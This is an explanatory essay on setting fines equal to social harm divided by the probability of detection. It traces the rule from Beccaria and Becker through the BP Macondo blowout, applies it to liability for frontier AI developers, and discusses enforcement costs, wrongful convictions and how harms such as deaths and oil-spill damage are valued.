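# Fines equal to social harm divided by the probability of detection

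## Harms that fall on other people, and ways to charge for them

In the economic analysis of law, one standard rule sets a fine equal to the harm an act does to other people, divided by the probability that the offender will have to pay. If a violation does $1 million of harm and inspectors catch one such violation in four, the fine is $4 million, so offenders pay an average of $1 million per violation, the same as the harm. The rule grew out of two older literatures, one on crime and one on harms such as factory smoke. More recently, an economist and a law professor have proposed versions of it for companies that build advanced AI.

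### A test that BP did not run

On April 20, 2010, BP was preparing to leave Macondo, an oil well it had just finished drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Contractors had pumped cement to the bottom to seal off the oil and gas. A team from the oilfield services company Schlumberger had waited on the rig for more than a day in case BP wanted a cement evaluation log, a set of measurements inside the well that would have given more direct evidence of whether the seal was good. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) put the price of the service at about $128,000. The signs at the surface looked good to BP's engineers, and they sent the team home that morning. Skipping the log probably also saved eight hours of rig time, worth nearly $180,000 at $533,000 a day. The cement had failed, and the well blew out that night, killing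 11 men and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

Skipping the log looked more ordinary at the time than it does now. According to the report, most operators would not have run it at that stage, but BP should have, because this cement job was riskier than most and BP's plan for leaving the well made the cement the only barrier. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told Congress that "nothing suggests that anyone put costs before safety" (Scientific American, *Congress Hammers BP CEO for Dodging Deepwater Spill Responsibility*). But according to the report, the BP team's risk register for Macondo, a list of what might go wrong and with what consequences, covered only consequences for time and cost, not safety.

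BP would bear some of the cost of a blowout itself, since it stood to lose the well. Much of the rest would fall on people such as fishing crews and hotel owners along the coast, who had no say in how BP tested its cement. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and are not paid or charged for it. The rig's crew are an in-between case, because they had taken paid work that they knew was dangerous, but nobody paid them extra for this particular shortcut. A company internalises a harm when it bears it as a private cost instead of leaving it to fall on others, and every charge in this section is meant to make companies do so.

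When a harm may never happen, the usual way to set the charge is to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that skipping the log saves BP $300,000 and adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a blowout that would cost other people $10 billion (all these figures except the saving are invented). The expected harm is $1 million. Skipping the log looks like a gain of $300,000 if BP expects to pay for none of that harm, and a loss of $700,000 if it expects to pay for all of it. If the added chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to $100,000. A company that had fully internalised the risk would then still skip the log and accept the added risk, and by this calculation it would be right to do so.

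This arithmetic treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion and a certain loss of $1 million as equally bad. A person or firm that sees them this way is risk neutral. Many people are risk averse, at least when the stakes are large relative to what they own. A householder, for example, will pay an insurer more than the expected loss from fire to avoid the risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economic theory, begin with risk-neutral offenders because the results are simplest in that case. They later relax the assumption, since a small chance of a huge fine is itself a burden on anyone who dislikes risk.

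### Taxes, fines and damages

A society can charge for a harm by taxing the activity, fining violations, or having courts order the injurer to pay damages to the victims. These methods differ in who gets the money and when, and above all in what someone has to know to set the amount.

| Charge | Who collects | When | What the state or court must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | The state | As the activity goes on, whether or not harm follows | The expected harm from each unit of the activity |
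| Fine | The state | After officials find and prove a violation | The harm, actual or expected, and the probability of detection |
| Damages | The victims | After harm has occurred and victims have sued | Who caused the harm and how large it was |

A tax works without anyone having to be caught, but its rate has to reflect everything that makes an activity more or less dangerous, and the state can rarely observe all of that. A flat tax on every deepwater well would have cost BP the same whether or not it ran the cement log. Shavell's main objection to taxes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) is that they leave out some of the variables that affect expected harm, whereas a court awarding damages only has to measure the harm that happened. But some injurers are never sued, which weakens the threat of damages. Shavell therefore recommends using liability fully and adding a tax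 to make up for the injurers who escape it. In a longer paper, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution* (2011), he adds that economists have long admired such taxes but governments have used them mainly against pollution.

The choice between fines and damages depends largely on whether victims know who harmed them. Victims of a broken contract or a car crash usually do, and Polinsky and Shavell suggest that this is why the law mostly leaves such cases to private suits, which use the victims' knowledge. Where victims don't know, as with many crimes and breaches of environmental rules, public investigators have to identify the culprit. The state can also fine people for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, before it causes harm.

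Damages are ordinarily compensatory. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), said that they aim, in theory, to leave the victim just as well off injured and compensated as never injured.

Courts mainly use two standards to decide who owes damages. Under negligence, the usual standard for car accidents, people pay for the harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. Courts apply strict liability largely to activities the law classes as "abnormally dangerous". Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the textbook examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

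In a negligence case, the judge or jury has to work out what reasonable care would have been and whether the defendant took it, while under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm. The difference could have mattered a good deal in the Macondo case. A court that judged BP's care by what most operators do might have excused it for skipping the log, but under strict liability the court would not have to judge BP's care at all.

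The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much people engage in a risky activity. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of driving. A careful driver under a negligence rule pays nothing for accidents and so has no reason to consider the danger that each extra mile brings to others. Strict liability makes drivers pay for the harm they cause even when they are careful, so they drive less. The advantage of negligence is that risk-averse people who take proper care do not face the threat of a ruinous judgment, provided that courts seldom make mistakes about who was careful.

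### From Beccaria to Hanson

Most of the rule's elements are old. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), held that "crimes are only to be measured by the injury done to society", not by the offender's intention or the victim's rank. He argued that a punishment achieves its purpose if the evil it brings, taking its certainty into account, exceeds the good that the offender expects from the crime. He called anything harsher tyrannical. He also thought that a small, certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that people hope to escape. This is hard to reconcile with the modern rule, under which a certain fine of $1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 fine deter a risk-neutral offender equally well.

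Jeremy Bentham turned these ideas into numbered rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The first is that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. The seventh is that the punishment must increase as it becomes less certain, which is the idea behind dividing by the probability of detection. For habitual offences such as counterfeiting, where the chance of discovery is very small, Bentham wanted one punishment to outweigh the profit of all the similar offences the culprit had probably got away with.

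Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham with essentially noting the modern formula. That seems a little generous as a reading of these rules, since Bentham scales up the offender's profit rather than the victims' loss. A punishment that always outweighs the profit is meant to stop every offence, while a fine based on harm lets people go ahead when they gain more from the act than others lose.

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou brought into economics the idea of basing a charge on harm. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he was concerned with lawful business. Smoke from factory chimneys damages buildings and vegetables and raises townspeople's bills for washing and artificial light, and the factory pays for none of it. Pigou called such effects "uncharged disservices". A contract between the factory and its customers could not correct them, because the people harmed were not parties to it.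 He therefore proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and pay bounties to those that benefit them. One of his examples was the British duty on petrol, which went towards the upkeep of the roads that motorists wore out. Detection played little part in his analysis, since a factory chimney is difficult to hide.

In 1968 the Chicago economist Gary Becker brought the two lines of thought together in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974), an article that revived a subject economists had largely neglected since Bentham. It treated crime as another activity with external harms, differing from Pigou's smoke mainly in that the state has to find the person responsible. On this account, people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. Becker defined the net damage from crime as the harm to others minus the gain to offenders,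 then added the cost of police, courts and punishment. He asked what level of enforcement would minimise the total loss. As he acknowledged, this amounts to the rather strange question of how many offences a society should permit.

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a short modern version of the rule in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*. The fine for each crime should be our best estimate of the social harm done by one more crime of that type, divided by the chance of catching it, plus enforcement costs. This is part of a larger scheme in which everyone carries insurance against fines and private bounty hunters prove the offences. The words "best estimate" are a useful addition because nobody will know the harm exactly, but somebody still has to put a number on it.

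### Why the idea has reached AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in something like BP's position on the morning of April 20. A developer that releases a model early or cuts its testing short keeps much of the gain. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. The harms he has in mind include catastrophes, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

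Pigou's remedy would be a tax. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) explains his preference for liability by comparing AI with climate change. Economists can estimate how much an extra ton of carbon dioxide adds to the risk, and every ton counts alike, but tracing a particular flood or drought to a particular emitter is extremely difficult, so a tax suits carbon emissions. Weil expects the reverse with AI. Nobody can say with much confidence how much a given training run or release raises the chance of disaster, so the state would not know what tax rate to set. But once an AI system has done some harm, investigators can often trace it to that system and to the people who built and deployed it. A tax on the computing power used in training, for example, would charge a reckless developer the same amount as a careful one of the same size.

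Weil also favours strict liability over negligence here. No one yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, and a negligence standard would only require developers to adopt safety practices that already exist. Under strict liability, a developer pays for whatever harm it does, so it has a reason to look for better practices. Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* reaches the same conclusion. Hanson, who is less worried than many about near-term catastrophe, argues that proper care is as hard for a court to judge for self-improving AI as it is for dynamite.

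Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, would give liability a smaller role. They see it as a way to fill gaps until regulators are ready, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation that benefits people who never pay for it. Weil's reply, which is close to Pigou's, is to subsidise those benefits directly and charge for the risks. This is sound, but it depends on the subsidies reaching the right work, and Weil accepts that people can reasonably dispute whether existing subsidies do.

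The claim about tracing also has limits, and Weil himself gives the best counterexample. In it, one company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it and catch up, and a third company responds to the pressure by rushing out a system that injures people. The first company contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

Catastrophes pose a different problem, because the developer may be unable to pay for the harm even if it can be traced. Weil told AXRP that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so most would go unpaid. He therefore proposes collecting earlier, by adding punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

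## Why the fine should equal harm divided by the chance of being caught

Weil's proposal, like Becker's and Hanson's, rests on a short calculation about when people break rules. Call the offender's gain g, the fine f, the harm to others h and the probability of detection p. A risk-neutral offender goes ahead when the gain is larger than the expected fine, which means when g is greater than pf. Society as a whole comes out ahead only when g is greater than h. The two tests agree for every possible offender if pf equals h, and dividing both sides by p gives the rule:

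f = h / p

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) reaches the same result by finding the fine that maximizes the total of gain minus harm, g − h, across everyone who commits the act. The fine itself does not appear in this total, because the state receives whatever the offender pays. Raising the fine slightly deters the people whose gain just equaled the expected fine, pf. If pf is below h, those people were gaining less than the harm they did, so the total rises when they stop. If pf is above h, they were gaining more than the harm they did, so the total falls. The total is therefore largest when pf equals h.

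### A company that skips a test

Suppose that a safety test costs a company $3 million, and that skipping it adds a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would do $500 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 million. Inspectors catch one in five of the companies that skip the test, and they fine those companies whether or not an accident has followed. (All these figures are invented.)

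A regulator who ignored the chance of detection might set the fine at $5 million, the same as the expected harm. The company would then expect to pay $1 million in fines and save $3 million by skipping the test, so it would skip it. That would save the company $3 million but cause other people $5 million of expected harm, for a net loss of $2 million. Under the rule, the fine is $5 million divided by the 0.2 chance of detection, or $25 million. Skipping the test would still save the company $3 million, but it would now cost $5 million in expected fines, so the company runs the test.

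A second company has older equipment, and the same test would cost it $8 million. It also faces a $25 million fine and expects to pay $5 million, so it skips the test. Economists who use the rule accept this result. The test would take $8 million worth of engineers' time and equipment away from other uses to prevent $5 million of expected harm, so forcing the company to run it would waste $3 million.

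| Fine | Expected fine | Company that saves $3 million | Company that saves $8 million | Net gain, compared with both running the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | Skips | Skips | $1 million |
| $25 million | $5 million | Tests | Skips | $3 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | Tests | Tests | None |

Any fine between $15 million and $40 million would have the same effect on these two companies. But a regulator seldom knows what each company would save, and $25 million is the only fine that gives the right result whatever the saving is. The main practical attraction of the rule is that the regulator can leave the company to work out its own gain. The regulator still has to estimate the harm and the probability of detection, which are both hard to estimate. Polinsky and Shavell point out that under a negligence standard, the state would have to find out the gain as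 well.

Under the rule, there is also no reason to punish repeat offenders more heavily. If the second company skips the test every year and pays the fine when inspectors catch it, it gains more each time than others lose. A higher fine for a bad record would only push it into wasteful testing. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that heavier fines for repeat offenders can make sense only where the ordinary fine is too low.

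This calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The fine goes to the state, and the people living near the plant may receive none of it. Becker wrote that the best fines fully compensate "victims", but he explained in a footnote that he meant the rest of society, not just the people actually harmed. Anyone who thinks the people near the plant have a right not to bear the risk will find this unsatisfying, even if total gains exceed total losses.

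The calculation also depends on several assumptions. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists them when applying the rule to a proposed pay scheme for employees who supervise AI systems. Under the scheme, an employee who approves defective work faces a fine equal to the damage the defect does divided by the chance of an audit. The employee then puts as much effort into checking as would be best for everyone. The proof assumes that the employee is risk neutral, that the chance of an audit is fixed, that the employer can collect the fine, and that effort affects nothing else the employee or society cares about. In practice, companies can make violations harder to find, and some cannot pay what they owe.

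### Enforcement costs and mistakes

Hanson's version of the rule adds enforcement costs to the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, work out which costs belong there. If it costs the state an amount k to impose each fine, the formula becomes:

f = h / p + k

In one example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of being caught, and imposing the fine costs the state $3,000. The fine should be $10,000 divided by 0.5, plus $3,000, for a total of $23,000. The polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which equals the $10,000 of harm plus the state's expected cost of $1,500. The $3,000 is not divided by the chance of detection because the state spends it only on polluters it has caught.

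The fine excludes the cost of looking for polluters because one more polluter doesn't raise that cost. An agency that tests the water in a lake spends the same amount however many firms pollute it. The fine also excludes the polluter's own legal costs, since the polluter already pays them.

Polinsky and Shavell give a general principle for costs that arise between detection and punishment. The state should divide each cost by the probability, when the cost arises, that the offender will end up paying. Suppose that inspectors notice two in five of the skipped safety tests, spend $1 million investigating each one, and prove half of them. Collecting a fine costs another $2 million. The probability that the offender will pay is 0.2 when the test is skipped, 0.5 when the investigation starts, and 1 when the fine is collected. Dividing the $5 million of harm by 0.2, the $1 million by 0.5, and the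 $2 million by 1 gives a fine of $29 million.

Courts and regulators also make mistakes. Let εA be the chance that an offender who comes under investigation is wrongly cleared, and εC the chance that an innocent party under investigation is wrongly fined. Here p is the chance of investigation, which in this model is the same for the guilty and the innocent, as it is for drivers whom the police stop at random for a breath test. An offender expects to pay p(1 − εA)f, and someone who obeys the law expects to pay pεCf. What deters people is the difference between the two:

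(1 − εA − εC) pf

Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence, a result that Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png. Wrongful acquittals reduce the chance that a violator pays, and p already includes them if it stands for the chance of finally having to pay. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because a company that might be fined even if it obeys the law gains less by obeying it. Becker's Chicago colleague Stigler (1974) had also noted, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

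If regulators wrongly clear 10% of the guilty companies they investigate and wrongly fine 5% of the innocent ones, the factor is 0.85, and the fine for skipping the test has to rise from $25 million to about $29.4 million. But a company that runs the test every time then has a 1 in 100 chance of paying that fine, an expected loss of $294,000, which may lead some careful companies to leave the business. Polinsky and Shavell report that Png's remedy is to subsidize everyone who takes part in the activity.

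### Becker's largest possible fine

The state can choose the probability of detection by hiring more or fewer inspectors. A fine of $25 million with a 20% chance of detection, $250 million with a 2% chance and $2.5 billion with a 0.2% chance all have an expected cost of $5 million. A risk-neutral company would treat them alike, and the last needs far fewer inspectors. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to bring the probability close to zero and raise the fine to match. Later economists added that nobody can pay more than they own, so the largest possible fine is the offender's entire wealth.

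Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught few of them. Longer sentences or larger fines seemed to save money on police, judges and juries. One practical obstacle he saw was that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme.

The state can save a little more by letting the expected fine fall slightly below the harm. If the expected fine for skipping the test were $4.9 million instead of $5 million, only companies that save between $4.9 million and $5 million by skipping it would start to do so. Each would do at most $100,000 more harm than it gained, and the regulator would need fewer inspections. Polinsky and Shavell show that some shortfall is always worthwhile in the basic model, because the first few companies no longer deterred do almost no net harm.

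Few governments set fines anywhere near the largest possible amount, and economists have offered several reasons not to. One is risk aversion. Under the rule, some people will be right to break the law, like the company that saves $8 million. The risk of a huge fine burdens them, and unlike the fine itself, that burden is a loss that nobody else gains. Risk-averse people are also easier to deter, so even with a fixed probability of detection, the best fine for them tends to be lower than h/p.

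Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, shows that this argument can hold not only for violations that are sometimes justified but also for acts such as tax evasion, where the harm always equals or exceeds any legitimate gain. Deterring every evader would often cost too much, so some people will still evade, and Kaplow counts the risk they bear as a loss. In one of his examples, each person starts with wealth of 12 and can commit an act that does harm of 1. Most would gain 0.1 from it and a few would gain 1. The best policy is a fine of 9.84 with a detection rate of about 0.6%, even though the state could fine people about 11.9.

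Even in that example, the best fine still takes about four-fifths of what a person owns, so risk aversion may explain little of why actual fines are low. Kaplow himself says that concern about risk is unlikely to justify fines so low that raising them a little would hardly add to anyone's burden, so a $50 parking fine needs some other explanation.

Wrongful convictions are a stronger reason to lower the fine. People who obey a law usually far outnumber those who break it, so even a small error rate can expose many innocent people to the penalty. Those who are risk averse suffer from the threat even if they never pay. Polinsky and Shavell say this can justify a substantial cut.

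*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models institutions, such as lenders, that score applicants partly on claims that are easy to fake. The lender chooses how often to check claims and how heavily to punish anyone it catches lying, but its checks sometimes flag honest applicants. Would-be liars respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. A lender that does not bear the harm of false accusations therefore prefers the heaviest penalty allowed and as few checks as possible. A planner who counts that harm checks more often and punishes less. If lying becomes more profitable, the planner does best to check more often and leave the penalty unchanged.

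This result assumes that doubling the penalty more than doubles the harm to an innocent person. If the harm only doubled, the fall in the number of false accusations would exactly cancel the increase in harm from each one, and rare checks with heavy penalties would look best again. The assumption is reasonable for an individual, since losing everything you own is usually more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it. It is less obviously true of a large company that could easily pay either penalty.

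Charging the largest possible fine for every offense also fails to discourage offenders from doing something worse. Stigler gave the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so "had just as well take $5,000". Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Someone who is going to break the law anyway should expect a larger penalty for a worse act. The ordinary rule provides this incentive because the expected fine rises with the harm. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, each gallon of waste that a polluter dumps in a lake does $100 of harm. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, dumping the other four gallons adds $400 to the expected fine, which equals the harm they do. If the fine for either amount would take everything the polluter has, it gives the polluter no reason to stop at one gallon.

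Marginal deterrence can even require a fine below h/p. Suppose a company can commit a lesser violation that does $1 million of harm or a worse one that does $10 million, each with a 10% chance of detection. The h/p formula gives fines of $10 million and $100 million, but the company can pay at most $50 million, so the expected fine for the worse violation is at most $5 million. If the company would gain $2 million from the lesser violation and $6.5 million from the worse one, its expected net gain is $1 million from the lesser and $1.5 million from the worse, and it chooses the worse. Cutting the fine for the lesser violation to $4 million raises the expected net gain from that violation to $1.6 million, so the company chooses it instead. The drawback, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge, is that the lower fine will tempt some companies that would otherwise have committed neither violation.

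Finally, the state often cannot choose a separate probability of detection for each offence. A police officer parked at the roadside sees drivers who litter as well as those who speed or run red lights. Cutting patrols to save money on littering would also mean catching fewer dangerous drivers, whose fines may already be at the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell show that patrols should be frequent enough to deal with the worst offences, and that the fine for each lesser offence should be its harm divided by the resulting probability of detection. I think this is the best answer to Becker's argument, because it explains why fines should usually equal h/p, not only why they should stop short of the maximum.

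### Whether an offender's gain should count

The rule counts the $8 million that the second company saves as a benefit to society like any other. Stigler objected to this as a general principle. He saw no evidence that society places any positive value on what a murderer, rapist or arsonist gains from the crime. He allowed a few exceptions, such as the arsonist who "warms the neighboring houses", but thought them too rare and too small to limit punishments.

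Polinsky and Shavell, citing Stigler and a 1990 article by Lewin and Trumbull, accept that if offenders' gains were not counted, society would want more deterrence, and possibly complete deterrence. A fine based on harm cannot guarantee complete deterrence, so the state would need a penalty that takes away the gain, which is Bentham's first rule adjusted for the chance of escape. For the company that saves $8 million and has a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $40 million.

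In many cases the two approaches lead to the same behaviour. If a thief would get $500 for goods worth $800 to their owner, a fine of $800 divided by the probability of detection is enough to stop the theft. The disagreement matters only when offenders gain more than others lose. Some of these cases support Stigler's view, since few people would excuse an assault because the attacker enjoyed it more than the victim suffered. Others support counting the gain. Polinsky and Shavell mention someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness, and if that person is lost and starving, most people would want the food taken and the owner paid.

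Business violations are often more like the cabin case than the assault case. When a company saves money on a test, it frees engineers and equipment for other work, which is a real benefit even if the company had no right to it. Regulators may also be unsure whether a practice is harmful on balance. Becker's example was agreements that restrict competition. Most economists thought these did more harm than good, but Joseph Schumpeter and others argued that some of them raised economic welfare. If fines equal the harm, nobody has to settle the argument in advance, because companies will drop the agreements that harm others more than they benefit the companies, and will keep the rest and pay the fines.

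Dividing the harm by the chance of being caught works only if the fine reflects the whole harm. A penalty that removes the offender's gain stops the violation even when the regulator has badly underestimated the harm, so there is good reason to prefer it where the harm could be enormous and the offender saves little by violating. But to set that penalty, the regulator has to know the largest gain any offender could make, or guess high. Complete deterrence may also cost more than it is worth, as Kaplow found even for acts that nobody should commit.

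### Benefits that developers do not capture

The other objection is that the rule counts the harm an activity does to outsiders but not the benefits it brings them. This objection underlies the worry about innovation that Weil was answering. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect the most capable AI systems to bring major benefits across many fields, but a developer will be able to charge for only some of them.

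A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes may not release a system that would benefit society overall. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $30 million, give other people $40 million of benefits they do not pay for, and do them $50 million of expected harm. The release would be worth $20 million to society as a whole. But the developer would lose $20 million if it had to pay for the full harm, so it would not release the system.

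Charging developers for only part of the harm would let this release go ahead, but it would weaken their incentive to reduce the risk. If this developer paid for a fifth of the harm, its expected charge would be $10 million. Now suppose that $15 million of extra safety work would cut the expected harm from $50 million to $10 million. At the reduced rate, the work would save the developer only $8 million in charges, so the developer would not do it, although it is worth $40 million to everyone else. At the full rate, the developer would do the work, pay $10 million for the remaining harm, and still make $5 million, so the full charge would no longer block the release.

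Weil argues that where developers can greatly reduce the risk without giving up much of the benefit, liability mostly pushes them to do so, even if that sometimes means going more slowly. He thinks excusing developers from paying for part of the harm makes sense only if full liability would eliminate more benefit to others than risk to others, and if the government has no more precise way to reward the benefit. He argues that subsidies such as grants, tax credits and prizes are more precise. In the example, a $40 million subsidy would lead the developer to release the system even if no extra safety work were possible, and would preserve its full incentive to do that work if it were possible.

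This reply is weak because someone has to set the subsidy. Weil rejected a tax because the danger a particular release creates is hard to predict, but the unpaid good it will do is not much easier to predict. He mentions that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, but that does not show that the money is close to the right amount for any given system. Prizes would help, because the government can award them after the benefits have appeared, just as courts measure harm after it has happened.

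A developer can also gain more than society does. If it skips a test to reach customers a month before its rival, much of its gain is business the rival loses, so society gains far less. An argument for reducing the charge because developers capture too little of the benefit would then have to allow for the cases in which they capture too much.

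## Estimating the harm

Lost income is the easiest part of the harm to measure, but even there the victim's loss can differ from society's. Suppose an oil spill costs a beach hotel $200,000 in bookings. The hotel spends $80,000 less on food, laundry and electricity, so its owners lose $120,000. If the guests go to another hotel nearby, which makes an extra $90,000 in profit, society loses only $30,000, plus whatever the guests lose by settling for their second choice. A court would award the first hotel about $120,000 in compensatory damages, but the h in the formula is closer to $30,000.

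Economists can use repair bills and market prices to estimate the damage to boats and buildings. Human deaths and oiled marshes have no market price, so economists have to estimate the harm in other ways.

### The value of a statistical life

People often pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. They buy smoke detectors and safer cars, and some take dangerous jobs because the wages are higher. From such choices, and from surveys, economists estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one life:

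value of a statistical life = amount paid / reduction in risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency gives an example of how to value reductions in the risk of death in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. In the example, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their individual risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

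The US Department of Health and Human Services values a statistical life at $14.1 million for 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. According to Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, the department took its range from a review of earlier studies and raised it by about 55% for inflation and growth in earnings since 2013. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated, gives nearly the same value, $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or nearly $12 million after inflation.

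The health department's high estimate is a little more than three times its low one. By these estimates, the harm from the deaths in an accident that kills ten people would be between $66 million and $215 million, a wide but usable range.

Some economists value years of life instead of lives, which gives less weight to a death at 85 than to one at 25. The health department divides $14.1 million by 23.1, the number of years a typical 40-year-old has left after discounting future years at 3% a year, and gets $611,000 per year of life. The economist Kip Viscusi's main new estimates, based on wages and death rates at work, are $600,000 to $800,000 at the same discount rate, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026).

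Agencies' attempts to vary the value of a life by age have drawn criticism or been withdrawn. EPA used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, which caused an outcry. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one figure for all ages. It explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys and that the value of a person's life would have halved on their eighteenth birthday.

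Courts generally award less for a death than regulators would count. Weil told AXRP that this is largely because American tort law leaves out the value of the life to the person who died. A regulator who estimated h from past court awards would therefore set fines too low for fatal accidents.

### Changes in federal practice

The estimate of a harm in the distant future also depends on the discount rate, which is how much less a dollar counts for each year of delay. In February 2025 the White House budget office replaced its 2023 guidance on weighing costs and benefits with the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2023 guidance recommended a rate of 2%, while the 2003 version recommends using both 3% and 7%. A $1 trillion loss 50 years from now is valued at $372 billion today at 2%, $228 billion at 3% and $34 billion at 7%.

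EPA had long estimated the deaths that air rules would prevent and multiplied them by the value of a statistical life. In January 2026, in its analysis of a rule for gas turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). A spokesperson told Carrier Management (2026) that "not monetizing" health effects was not the same as ignoring them.

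Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, answer in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels have repeatedly approved its methods. They also point out that compliance costs are uncertain, yet EPA still gives those in dollars. They argue that if costs have a dollar figure and benefits do not, the agency will tend to issue rules that are too weak.

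The missing figure probably mattered little for the turbine rule, which EPA (2026) expected to change nitrogen oxide emissions by fewer than 300 tons a year through 2032. A missing figure would matter a great deal for other rules. When EPA tightened its fine particle standard in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. The assumptions behind such figures can also reverse a conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis of EPA's case for dropping vehicle emissions standards, in which correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors turned a projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion.

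### What households would pay to prevent another oil spill

The Macondo blowout killed wildlife and fouled marshes that nobody owned. This harmed people who had fished there or visited the beaches, as well as people who had never been to the Gulf of Mexico but cared about it. Economists call what the latter group lost "non-use" value. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) explains that researchers can measure it with a contingent valuation survey, in which they ask people questions designed to reveal how much they value avoiding the damage.

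The federal and state officials responsible for the Gulf's natural resources commissioned such a survey. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) describes the survey, which took more than three years to design. From October 2013 to July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 randomly chosen adults in their homes, with a response rate of 48%. The interviewers told each person what the spill had done, that another would happen within 15 years, and that a government programme could prevent the same damage. According to *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017), the programme would have required companies to drill a relief well alongside each new well, so that they could stop a blowout in days instead of months.

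Each person then voted for or against the programme at a one-time household tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435, which the researchers assigned at random. The researchers preferred a vote to asking people how much they would pay. If someone believes that the vote may influence the government and that the tax would be compulsory, their best strategy is to vote honestly. To make this believable, the team sent a letter on Department of Commerce letterhead before each interview.

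The researchers also varied the damage described. Some people read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Support fell as the tax rose and was higher when the programme would prevent more damage, as would be expected if people were answering sensibly.

A vote in favour at $135 shows only that the household would pay at least $135, so the researchers calculated a lower bound for the average. It was $136 for the shorter list of injuries and $153 for the longer one. Multiplying $153 by the 112.6 million households the sample represented gives $17.2 billion.

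That is a large sum to draw from answers to a hypothetical question. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman had argued in *Contingent Valuation* (1994) that such surveys do not measure real preferences and that courts should not use them to set damages. They were concerned, among other things, that people seem to express general approval of a good cause and would name much the same sum for a small benefit as for a large one. The BP survey results only partly resolve this concern. Support rose with the damage, but adding injuries to dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles raised the average by just $17, or one-eighth. This could mean that people cared less about each further injury, or that most of them were voting to protect the Gulf in general.

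The $17.2 billion estimate may also be too low. It is a lower bound, and it measures what people would pay to prevent a spill. People usually demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it, and after a spill they have already suffered the loss.

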